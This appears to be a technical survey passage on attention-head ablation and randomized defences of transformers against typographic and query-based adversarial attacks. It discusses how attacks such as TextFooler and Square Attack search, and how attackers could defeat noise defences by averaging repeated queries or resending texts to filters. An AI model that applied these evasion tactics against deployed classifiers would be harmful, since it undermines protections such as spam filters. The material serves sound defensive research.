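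Dropout can also remove whole attention heads. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) switches off random heads during training and scales up the rest to compensate. The drop rate starts at 0.2, falls to zero early in training and then climbs back to 0.2. In English–German translation, this raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, from 28.7 to 29.4, while ordinary attention dropout left it at 28.7. In a small text classifier trained from scratch, accuracy on IMDB film reviews rose from 90.85% to 91.95%.

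Zhou and colleagues removed the most important head from the attention that links the translation to the source sentence. The standard model lost 1.05 BLEU, and the one trained with scheduled DropHead lost 0.70. Training with missing heads had made the model less dependent on any one of them, but the test left the input intact, so it doesn't show whether the model would cope better with missing or corrupted words.

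## Switching off random attention heads in a trained model

Scheduled DropHead prepares a network for missing heads during training. Switching off random heads in a model without that preparation may barely affect its accuracy or may eliminate most of it, depending on the model and on which heads are chosen. It rarely makes the model reliably more robust, although in one test on attacked images it worked about as well as switching off heads that researchers had carefully selected.

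### What goes in a head's place

Joining the head outputs and multiplying them by a matrix is the same as giving each head $h$ its own block $W_h$ of that matrix and adding up the results:

$$\text{layer output}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}o_hW_h.$$

Replacing a head's output $o_h$ with a vector $r$ changes the layer's output by $(r-o_h)W_h$, so the damage depends on $r$ as well as on the head.

In the example "the cat slept", the tokens had values of 10, 20 and 30, and the head's output for "slept" was 21.5. Zero replacement changes that output to 0. Mean replacement changes it to the head's average output over many texts, say 18. Random replacement uses the output of another, randomly chosen head, which might be −7. Some experiments keep the head but make its attention uniform, so each token gets a third of the weight and the output is 20.

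Zero is not a neutral choice. If a head's output is usually near 18, the later layers have learned to work with values near 18 and may never have received a 0. Suppose the head's output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the head that supplies the random replacement has mean $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma'^2$. If the two outputs are independent, the average squared changes are

$$\text{zero: }\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \text{mean: }\sigma^2,\qquad \text{random: }\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

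With means of 18 and −7 and standard deviations of 3, these come to 333, 9 and 643. The mean is the constant that changes the output least, because it removes only the part that varies with the input. A small change in a layer's output can still greatly reduce accuracy if the later layers are sensitive to it.

### Text that misleads image models

CLIP is a type of image model that learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. Because it also learns to recognize written words, it can classify a cat with the word "Goose" across it as a goose. To find the heads responsible, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, broke each head's output down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched off heads whose patterns respond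 mainly to patches with writing on them, or to images that have little in common except writing.

They also tried this on Gemma-3 12B, a language model that accepts images. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers of the part of the model that processes images. The table shows how many of 3,166 multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly on clean images and at three levels of attack.

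| Images | All heads on | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,000 | 2,996 | 2,986 |
| Easy attack | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,641 |
| Medium attack | 1,539 | 1,572 | 1,571 |
| Hard attack | 1,477 | 1,485 | 1,457 |

On the easy and medium attacks, switching off random heads worked as well as switching off the selected ones. Without this control, the gains of 31 and 33 answers would have looked like evidence that the method had found the heads that read. Switching off the selected heads worked better on the hard attack, by 28 answers, and lost fewer points on clean data, 0.13 against 0.44.

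Removing any group of heads has side effects unrelated to what those heads do. For example, it weakens the attention's contribution to the layer, which gives the layer's other inputs more influence. Removing random heads from the same layers has similar side effects, so the effect of a method's selection is only the difference between removing its selected heads and removing random ones. The Random Ablation model was the equivalent control for Elliptical Attention.

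The gains were larger on another model of this kind, Qwen3-VL 8B. Switching off the selected heads added 54 to 67 correct answers at each level of attack and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. But Liu and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen heads for Qwen, so it is unclear how much of this gain depends on the choice of heads.

Even the 28-answer lead on Gemma is weak evidence for the selection method, because Liu and colleagues drew the random heads only once. A paired test on the questions gives $p=0.03$, which suggests that these two groups of heads differ on the hard attack. But another random draw might have done better or worse, so the test can't show that the selected group is better than random groups in general. A selection method no better than chance would still beat a single random draw half the time. Liu and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their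 selection is superior on models like Gemma.

### Twenty draws instead of one

For CLIP itself, they drew twenty random groups of heads for each of five models, with as many heads in each group as their method had selected. CLIP has an extra token whose final vector represents the whole image. Instead of zeroing the chosen heads, they made this token attend only to itself in those heads, which cuts it off from the image patches. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the range over the twenty draws in brackets.

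| CLIP model | Attacked: selected | Attacked: random | Clean: selected | Clean: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 (−35.9 to +11.8) | −0.4 | −11.6 (−62.1 to +0.1) |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 (−45.3 to +11.7) | −0.3 | −8.2 (−55.5 to −0.6) |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 (−14.1 to +16.5) | −0.5 | −4.3 (−23.3 to −1.5) |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 (−19.5 to +16.4) | −0.8 | −3.9 (−24.0 to +0.2) |
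| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 (−45.6 to +12.6) | −3.3 | −8.9 (−54.3 to −0.6) |

Here the choice of heads clearly matters. The selected group beat all twenty random groups on attacked images in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. If the selection were no better than chance, the probability of this result would be 1 in 21 for one model and about 1 in 4 million for all five.

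These results also show that a single random draw can be misleading. For ViT-L/14, the selected heads raised accuracy under attack by 14.6 points. Their advantage over a single random control could have been anywhere from 3 to 60 points, depending on the draw. The worst draws may have included many heads from the same layer, because Liu and colleagues drew from all the late layers together instead of matching the number of heads in each layer, which they had done for Gemma.

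On average, random removal helped under attack in only two of the five models. In ViT-H/14 it gained 7.9 points on attacked images and lost 4.3 on clean ones, so it would help overall if more than about 35% of images carried misleading text. Removing the selected heads works better on both kinds of image, so random removal is useful only when there is no way to select heads.

Switching off the selected heads lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point on average, but by 3.3 points in the largest model. Switching a head off only when its output is unusually large reduces the average loss to 0.2 points and keeps most of the protection. These figures measure only object recognition. The method probably also makes the model worse at reading signs and labels, since it disables heads that respond to writing, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

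### When random heads matter as much as selected ones

Random controls have also changed researchers' views of which heads matter in language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how a model picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt. They compared two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task.

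Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, mainly by replacing each head's output with its mean. Removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. This doesn't by itself confirm earlier claims that induction heads drive in-context learning, because many heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models above one billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy when they spared the top induction heads.

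A method can beat a random control even when its explanation is wrong, because the selected heads may share some other property that random heads lack. The choice of measure can change the result too. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in the larger models.

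The main experiment's conclusions held when it was repeated with the switched-off heads' outputs replaced by zeros or by the output of another random head. None of these experiments altered the prompts, so they measure only performance on clean data.

### Damaged number sequences

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) removed attention heads from a model and also contaminated its input. They trained a small attention-only transformer, with ten layers of eight heads each, to continue clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on them. They then replaced some of the numbers with 0 and made four, six or eight heads in one layer attend uniformly to all the tokens so far. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten choices of layer.

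| Numbers replaced | All heads intact | 4 heads uniform | 6 heads uniform | 8 heads uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Uniform attention did not protect the model, but it did little harm. The largest loss was 3.7 points, when four heads were uniform and half the numbers were replaced. With all eight heads uniform on the same sequences, the loss was only 0.1 points. A real effect would probably grow with the number of heads, so the 3.7 points may be largely chance.

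Garg and Beck conclude that recovery from damaged input doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The averages fit this conclusion, but the test is mild, since switching off all eight heads in a layer removes only a tenth of the model's 80. For each layer, they drew three random groups of each size (except eight, where only one group is possible), and they don't report how the groups differed. The standard deviations they publish equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for an accuracy of $p$, which is the spread of right and wrong answers. A group that mattered somewhat more than the others could therefore go unnoticed in the average.

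They also don't report accuracy with uniform heads on undamaged sequences, so the loss on clean data is unknown. A large loss is unlikely, because the average loss is at most one point when 10% of the numbers are replaced.

Training on damaged sequences helped far more. The original model still got half its answers right with 40% of the numbers replaced. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned it on sequences with half the numbers replaced, it got half its answers right with 90% replaced, and its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

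### Junk inside the attention

A head's output can also go wrong because some of the values it averages are junk. Ordinary attention has no good way to avoid this, since the weights sum to one even when none of the tokens is relevant. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested ways for a head to switch itself partly off. One of them, the sink logit, adds a learned term to the softmax:

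$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The weight on the extra term adds nothing to the output. In "the cat slept", setting $b_h=2$ would lower the total weight on the three tokens from 1 to 0.60 and the output from 21.5 to 12.9. If the scores were all very low, the output would be close to zero. Zero replacement sets a head's output to zero for every input, whereas the sink logit brings it close to zero only when no token matches the query well.

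Wang also tested two gates that shrink individual values before the head averages them. The norm gate shrinks short values, and the projection gate can learn which directions to suppress. He trained language models with each mechanism, then added junk taken from the values of unrelated texts to the shortest quarter of the values in every head. He scaled the junk to a fraction or multiple of the head's median value length, called the dose. The table shows results for models with 124 million parameters, in nats per token.

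| Model | Clean improvement | Rise in loss, dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 0.018 | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

At a dose of 0.4, junk raises perplexity by 12% in the plain model and by 2% in the model with a sink logit. The sink logit protects the model by reducing the share of attention on the affected values from 36% to 20%. The norm gate fails at high doses because the added junk makes short values long enough to pass. None of these mechanisms is random, and all of them slightly improve clean performance, unlike switching off random heads. The injection results come from a single training run per model, but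 the sink logit, both alone and combined with the projection gate, gave similar protection at 350 million parameters.

When Wang added junk to the shorter half of the values at a dose of 0.4, values from unrelated texts raised the plain model's loss by 0.48 nats, while Gaussian noise of the same length raised it by only 0.032. A network that tolerates Gaussian noise may therefore still be vulnerable to junk that resembles real data. In random replacement, another head's output could likewise do more harm than Gaussian noise of equal size.

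## Random attention against attackers who can only send queries

Defences against query attacks redraw their random numbers for every query, so an attacker who sees the output change can't tell whether the altered input or the noise caused it. Removing random heads once doesn't have this effect, because the network still gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. In transformers, redrawing the noise usually lowers clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. But the noise mostly makes the inputs that fool the model harder to find rather than removing them, so an attacker who can send many more queries recovers part of the lost success rate.

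### How a query attack searches

A score-based attacker can keep track of the margin,

$$L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}f_i(x),$$

which is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class. The attack has succeeded once the margin is negative. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe two ways to get there. One is to estimate the gradient from small random changes $u$:

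$$\hat\nabla L=\sum_u\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x)}{\eta}\,u.$$

In one method, the attacker moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin. The other, Square Attack's random search, keeps a change only if the margin falls.

A decision-based attacker can't compute the margin, so it measures how far an image can move in a given direction before the label changes, and searches for the direction where that distance is shortest.

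Attacks on text need a different search because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, tested their defence against three common attacks. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures its importance by how far the score of the correct class falls, and then replaces the most important words with synonyms. BERT-Attack masks each word instead of deleting it and takes its substitutes from the language model BERT. TextBugger also misspells words.

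All these attacks compare the model's outputs for slightly different inputs, so they depend on small differences that noise can reverse.

### How much noise it takes

Suppose a change to an image lowers the margin from 0.90 to 0.88, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and the attacker sees the margin rise instead of fall 39% of the time.

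Nguyen and colleagues analyse the general case. The attacker draws each change from a normal distribution with variance $\mu$ per coordinate, and the defence adds noise with variance $\nu$ to a hidden state $h$. If both are small, the probability that the attacker draws the wrong conclusion is

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\mu}}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}\right).$$

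Nguyen and colleagues show only that the probability rises with this ratio, but the exact formula follows from their assumptions. The formula contains a 2 because each comparison uses two noisy answers. If noise and signal are equally large, the attacker is wrong 25% of the time. This rises to 40% with three times as much noise as signal, and to 47% with ten times as much. It never exceeds 50%, so beyond some point extra noise lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness.

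The attacker can reduce the noise by repeating queries. In the example, sending each of the two images 50 times and averaging the answers cuts the noise in the comparison from 0.07 to 0.01 and the error rate from 39% to 2%. But the attack then needs 50 times as many queries, which take time and money and may look suspicious to whoever runs the service. Larger changes to the image strengthen the signal without extra queries, but they give a cruder estimate of the gradient.

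The defender therefore wants noise that is large compared with the attacker's changes. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that the ratio of the noise to those changes determines how well noise on the input protects a model, including against adaptive attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on noisy images, which let them add more noise to each query without losing clean accuracy.

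Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the noisy model's average output equals the original model's, which is why averaging works so well in their analysis. Under this assumption, any input that fools the original model also fools the noisy one on average. They count an attack as successful only if the average output is wrong. This rule is sensible because a random model sometimes gives a wrong answer by chance, and an attacker who sends thousands of queries will eventually get one.

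### Dropping patches and coordinates in image models

Gu and colleagues tested their three kinds of inference-time randomness on vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Patch drop removes patches, patch permutation shuffles the position codes of some patches, and attention perturbation drops coordinates of the queries and keys.

The rates for dropping and permuting patches ranged from 1% to 10%. Gu and colleagues don't give the rate for coordinates.

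Attention perturbation is similar to the Random Ablation model, but its random weights are either 0 or 1 instead of spread between 0 and 1. Its noise can be much milder. If a match between a query and a key depends on one coordinate, dropping coordinates with probability $\alpha$ gives the score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ times its mean. This ratio is 10% when $\alpha$ is 1% and 33% when $\alpha$ is 10%, compared with 57% for the Random Ablation model. This may be why a network can tolerate the noise without having trained with it.

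The table compares these defences with others under Square Attack, which ran for 100 iterations and could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8/255. Small Noise Defense, the subject of *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), adds Gaussian noise to the input. Gu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set and attacked 1,000 of its images. All figures are percentages.

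| Defence | ViT-tiny: clean accuracy | ViT-tiny: attacks that failed | ViT-small: clean accuracy | ViT-small: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.48 | 0.9 | 81.40 | 1.2 |
| Noise on the input | 75.18 | 41.14 | 81.38 | 72.0 |
| Noise on all layers | 74.81 | 72.2 | 81.40 | 33.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.19 | 63.2 | 80.97 | 89.5 |
| Patch drop | 75.09 | 70.0 | 81.39 | 90.6 |
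| Patch permutation | 75.48 | 64.2 | 81.40 | 92.6 |
| Attention perturbation | 74.55 | 72.1 | 80.98 | 95.4 |

On ViT-small, patch drop stops 90.6% of attacks and input noise stops 72.0%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Attention perturbation stops the most attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 0.42 points. On ViT-tiny, the advantage of non-additive randomness is less clear, because ordinary noise on all layers stops slightly more attacks than attention perturbation and gives slightly higher clean accuracy.

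Each row shows one setting from a range, so the ranking depends partly on which settings Gu and colleagues chose to print. They also plotted the whole range for Square Attack and five other attacks, including HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which use only the predicted class. They report that their three methods offered a better trade-off than the alternatives under all six attacks. Combining the three methods was only about as effective as the average of the three used separately. Fine-tuning ViT-small with the randomness switched on raised the share of failed attacks from 92.6% to 98.4% and left clean accuracy at 81.4%.

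Gu and colleagues call the 92.6% a robust accuracy, but a model can't normally be more accurate under attack than on clean images. The figure makes sense if it is the share of attacks that failed on images the model first classified correctly. Accuracy under attack would then be about 75%, which is still a strong result for a change that needs no training.

The main weakness is the attack. A hundred iterations were enough to fool the undefended ViT-small on nearly every image, but they leave almost no room for repeated queries. Gu and colleagues argue that averaging wouldn't work, for two reasons. One is that averaging takes too many queries, which is a fair point about cost. The other is that the estimated gradients would still be wrong because the network is highly non-linear. That isn't true of an attacker who averages the output probabilities. If $F(x)$ is the model's average output over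 its random draws $r$ and $r'$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\beta u,r)-f(x-\beta u,r')\big]=F(x+\beta u)-F(x-\beta u),$$

however non-linear $f$ is. Averaging therefore gives the attacker the correct comparison for the average model, which is the model it needs to fool. Gu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

None of the original tests of the defences in the table included GSBAK, a newer score-based attack from 2025 cited in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

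### Noise in the hidden states of text classifiers

AdvFooler, a defence by Hoang and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states in every layer of a trained text classifier, without further training. The defender raises the noise until clean accuracy falls by a chosen amount, at most 1% in the experiments.

The noise mainly disturbs the ranking of words. If a word's true importance is $I$, the attacker measures a random number with mean $I$ and variance

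$$\nu\left(\|\nabla_h f_y(x)\|^2+\|\nabla_h f_y(\tilde x)\|^2\right),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the text without the word. (The paper prints the norms without the squares, which looks like a slip.) Suppose the most important word has an importance of 0.30 and an ordinary word 0.20, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary word then ranks higher 24% of the time. In a long text, many ordinary words have a chance to overtake the important one. In one news item, the noise moved the top rank from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

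Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, and on IMDB film reviews. They used the language models BERT and RoBERTa and attacked 1,000 texts from each collection. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the defence.

| Data and model | Clean | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 95.14 → 93.67 | 35.2 → 50.1 | 36.8 → 50.1 | 46.5 → 53.4 |
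| AG News, RoBERTa | 95.05 → 94.21 | 38.4 → 51.7 | 41.0 → 53.3 | 47.3 → 57.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.14 → 91.90 | 9.2 → 42.4 | 11.9 → 49.1 | 8.9 → 40.7 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.23 → 92.69 | 6.9 → 62.2 | 11.4 → 63.7 | 8.2 → 49.4 |

The defence adds 7 to 15 points on AG News and 32 to 55 on IMDB. The gain may be larger on IMDB partly because the attacker could change only up to 10% of the words in a review, compared with 30% in a news item, so choosing the wrong words wastes more of the allowance.

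Clean accuracy falls by 0.2 to 1.5 points. For BERT on AG News, Hoang and colleagues report a drop of 0.53 points, but the accuracies they give, 95.14% and 93.67%, differ by 1.47. The drops they report for that model only fit a baseline of 94.2%, which matches the undefended model's accuracy on the 1,000 attacked texts. AdvFooler's accuracy on those texts works out to 92.6%, a drop of about 1.6 points. Whether the drop is 1.47 or 1.6 points, it exceeds the 1% limit they set.

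AdvFooler also works on top of adversarial training. FreeLB, a method that trains on perturbed word vectors, has 49.9% accuracy under TextFooler attacks on AG News. Adding AdvFooler raises that to 63.2% and lowers clean accuracy by 0.46 points. Some defences do better under attack than AdvFooler alone. For example, SAFER, which votes over predictions on many copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in, is 1.4 to 3.7 points more accurate for BERT on IMDB. But SAFER takes 24 times as long as the plain model, while AdvFooler takes only 3% longer.

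### Before or after attention

Hoang and colleagues added the noise to either the input or the output of each attention layer, and either to all tokens or only to the class token, an extra token whose final vector the classifier reads. Comparing these placements gives some idea of how much attention matters to the defence. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under TextFooler.

| Where the noise goes | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa |
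|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors at the input | 90.78 / 27.8 | 92.02 / 29.8 | 94.57 / 45.5 | 94.72 / 48.5 |
| Before attention, all tokens | 91.05 / 28.7 | 92.97 / 28.7 | 94.47 / 49.0 | 93.01 / 39.3 |
| Before attention, class token | 91.76 / 25.6 | 92.64 / 33.3 | 93.43 / 38.9 | 94.31 / 41.9 |
| After attention, all tokens | 90.82 / 30.2 | 91.41 / 36.4 | 94.59 / 48.6 | 94.21 / 53.3 |
| After attention, class token | 91.90 / 49.1 | 92.69 / 64.7 | 93.67 / 50.1 | 94.63 / 50.2 |

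On IMDB, adding noise to the class token after attention beats every alternative by at least 18 points and lowers clean accuracy less than most of them do. One possible reason is that attention averages over many tokens, which dilutes earlier noise before it reaches the class token's vector, whereas noise added after attention enters that vector directly.

On AG News, no placement of the noise is clearly best. With BERT, adding noise to all tokens before attention protects almost as well as adding it to the class token after attention, and clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher. With RoBERTa, adding noise after attention to all tokens protects better against TextFooler and TextBugger than adding it to the class token, but slightly worse against BERT-Attack. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the class token is in general the better place to add noise, but only the IMDB results support this.

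Their main results for AG News use the class token for BERT and all tokens for RoBERTa. If they chose these positions after seeing the attack results, the main figures somewhat overstate robustness.

### What ten times as many queries buy

Hoang and colleagues also tested attackers who send the same query several times and average the answers. The normal budget was 50 queries per word, or 2,000 for a 40-word news item. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

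| Data and attack | No defence | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, same budget | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 40.5 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 38.6 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

With the normal budget, averaging makes the attack much weaker, because the attacker runs out of queries before finding a text that fools the model. With ten times the budget, averaging removes about two thirds of AdvFooler's protection on AG News, but only 11% to 21% on IMDB. The 21% figure is uncertain because Hoang and colleagues report two values for AdvFooler's ordinary TextFooler score on IMDB. It is 49.1 in the main results, which the table above uses, but 40.7 in the comparison with averaging, the same as AdvFooler's BERT-Attack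 score in the main results. If 40.7 were correct, averaging would not have helped this attack at all.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against AdvFooler. That depends on the price of a query and on what the attacker stands to gain, but 20,000 queries for one news item is a lot for most purposes. However, they averaged in a simple way, and they don't state how many times they repeated each query. An attacker could use fewer queries by repeating only the close comparisons.

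Noise is even more effective against an attacker who sees only labels. This attack starts from a text with the wrong label and moves it back towards the original until the label is about to flip, so it ends very close to the boundary between classes, where a little noise is enough to change the answer. Under this attack, noise raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount. To score the attack, Hoang and colleagues sent each final text to the model five times and took the most common answer. They didn't test an attacker who does the same check before stopping and keeps searching if the text fails.

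### Taking attention away from the most attended tokens

AdvFooler would work much the same way in a network without attention. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (Shen, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on the idea that attacks on text succeed by misdirecting attention.

In one experiment, the five most attended tokens in each of BERT's last six layers were joined into a sentence, which the model then classified. For Amazon reviews, the model's confidence differed by 0.37 on average between attacked texts and their originals. Randomly masking 10% of the original's words changed confidence by only 0.19. For toxic comments on Twitter, the figures were 0.53 and 0.006.

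They also ran a fine-tuned BERT on attacked texts that had fooled it, this time forcing it to use the attention weights from the original texts. It then classified 87% to 91% of the attacked texts correctly.

This is good evidence that restoring attention is enough to undo most attacks, but weaker evidence that misdirected attention causes them, because attacked texts are fragile and other changes undo them too. When Shen and colleagues only turned on ordinary dropout, the same kind of model classified 41% to 53% of attacked texts correctly. The original attention weights also carry information about the original text. A useful control would substitute weights from an unrelated text of the same length.

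Dynamic Attention itself works as follows:

1. In each layer, add up the attention that every token receives, over all heads and all queries.
2. Rank the tokens by this total, leaving out special tokens such as the class token.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 10% and 20% of the text's length.
4. Multiply the attention on the top $m$ tokens by a factor $\beta$, which is 0 for a fine-tuned BERT.

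For a text of 36 tokens, $m$, the number of most attended tokens that lose their attention, is between 3 and 7 and is drawn again for every layer and every run. The remaining weights keep their values, so they no longer sum to one. If "cat" were the top token in "the cat slept", removing its attention would reduce the head's output from 21.5 to 8.2. Much of this defence is deterministic, because only $m$ is random and the most attended 10% of tokens always lose their attention.

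The table shows clean accuracy and TextFooler's success rate, both in percent. Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning freeze BERT's weights and train only some extra vectors. The dropout model keeps its 10% training dropout on at inference.

| Model and data | Clean: plain | Clean: Dynamic Attention | Clean: dropout | Attack success: plain | Attack success: Dynamic Attention | Attack success: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
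| BERT, fine-tuned, Amazon | 93.00 | 93.07 | 93.20 | 47.53 | 52.90 | 45.18 |
| BERT, prefix-tuned, Amazon | 94.80 | 93.40 | 94.60 | 78.48 | 67.31 | 53.18 |
| BERT, prompt-tuned, Amazon | 90.60 | 90.20 | 91.60 | 77.70 | 65.63 | 75.22 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 93.60 | 93.20 | 92.40 | 75.85 | 78.74 | 54.76 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Twitter | 93.60 | 92.13 | 93.67 | 41.67 | 45.32 | 49.15 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Enron spam | 98.27 | 96.73 | 98.33 | 44.02 | 15.98 | 14.23 |

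Dynamic Attention lowers the attack success rate in three of the six cases and raises it slightly in the other three. Ordinary dropout protects better in four of the six, and usually loses less performance on clean data. These results give little reason to target the most attended tokens when the attacker queries the model directly. Dynamic Attention does increase the attacker's work. TextFooler needed 651 queries per text against the fine-tuned Amazon model with Dynamic Attention, up from 379 without it.

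But many of these successes were due to chance. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful as soon as one answer gave the wrong label with a confidence above 0.6. When they resent the successful texts to the fine-tuned Amazon model with Dynamic Attention, only 24.8% worked again. If we count only texts that worked twice, TextFooler's success rate falls from 52.9% to about 13% with Dynamic Attention and from 45.2% to about 12% with dropout. The plain model's rate stays at 47.5%. By this standard both random defences work well, though an attacker who knew about the randomness would retest each text before stopping.

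Dynamic Attention's clearest advantage over dropout is that its answers vary less. Shen and colleagues used TextFooler to prepare texts on the plain fine-tuned model and then sent them to the randomised models. With one try per text, 33% of the texts fooled Dynamic Attention and 47% fooled dropout. When the attacker could send each text ten times and needed only one wrong answer, 48% fooled Dynamic Attention and 93% fooled dropout. Someone trying to get one spam message through a filter could easily exploit this variation by resending the message, so the more consistent defence is safer there.

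Shen and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the vectors of 10% of the tokens, which is closer to contamination than to an attack. They counted a text as robust only if the model classified all 500 noisy copies correctly. The plain model did best, with Dynamic Attention keeping on average 98% of the plain model's robustness and dropout 83%. The test is harder for random models, because they also have to be right under 500 draws of their own noise, but the results give no sign that either defence helps against random damage.

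Any harm to clean output is harder to judge when the model generates text. Shen and colleagues applied Dynamic Attention to T5, a language model that translates and summarises, and compared its output with the plain model's output for the clean text. For English-to-French translation, the defence raised the overlap (BLEU, from 0 to 1) under TextFooler from 0.48 to 0.52. On clean text, the overlap was 0.82 with the defence and, by definition, 1 without it. The defence therefore changed clean translations considerably, while the gain under attack was small. Since the reference was the plain model's output and not a human translation, we don't know whether the changed translations were worse.

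### Robust attention without randomness

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, also change attention in a trained model without retraining, but their method is deterministic. It starts from the fact that a head's ordinary output is the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\,\|v_j-z\|^2,$$

where $a_j$ are the attention weights and $v_j$ the values. Squaring the distances gives a value that is far from the others a large influence on $z$. ProTransformer replaces the square with a penalty that stops growing beyond a distance $\gamma$. To find the new minimum, it starts from the ordinary output and repeatedly computes

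$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j-z\|}-\frac{1}{\gamma},\,0\right).$$

Values far from the current estimate lose weight, and those further away than $\gamma$ drop out. Three rounds are usually enough.

When a junk token with value −40 replaced "cat" in "the cat slept", the ordinary output fell from 21.5 to −2.7. With $\gamma=40$, which suits these invented numbers, three rounds give 20.0 for the intact input and 11.7 for the damaged one. The junk token drops out after the first round. The output still falls because the method can't recover the missing "cat", but the fall is about a third as large.

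Dynamic Attention removes tokens because they receive a lot of attention, even if they matter most, while ProTransformer removes tokens because their values disagree with the rest. The table compares it with AdvFooler on AG News, showing accuracy in percent without and with each defence.

| Defence and model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFooler, BERT | 95.14 → 93.67 | 36.8 → 50.1 | 35.2 → 50.1 |
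| ProTransformer, BERT | 94.2 → 93.2 | 19.7 → 39.2 | 31.7 → 48.3 |
| AdvFooler, RoBERTa | 95.05 → 94.21 | 41.0 → 53.3 | 38.4 → 51.7 |
| ProTransformer, RoBERTa | 93.4 → 93.7 | 13.0 → 24.4 | 32.5 → 34.3 |

The two groups must have run different versions of TextFooler, since undefended BERT scores 36.8% in one paper and 19.7% in the other, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. Hou and colleagues also tuned ProTransformer's $\gamma$ for the best results. With BERT, ProTransformer gains more than AdvFooler (19.5 points against 13.3 under TextFooler). With RoBERTa, the two gain similar amounts under TextFooler, but under TextBugger AdvFooler gains 13.3 points and ProTransformer 1.8. Randomness therefore isn't necessary for gains of this size, though it may be more dependable across models.

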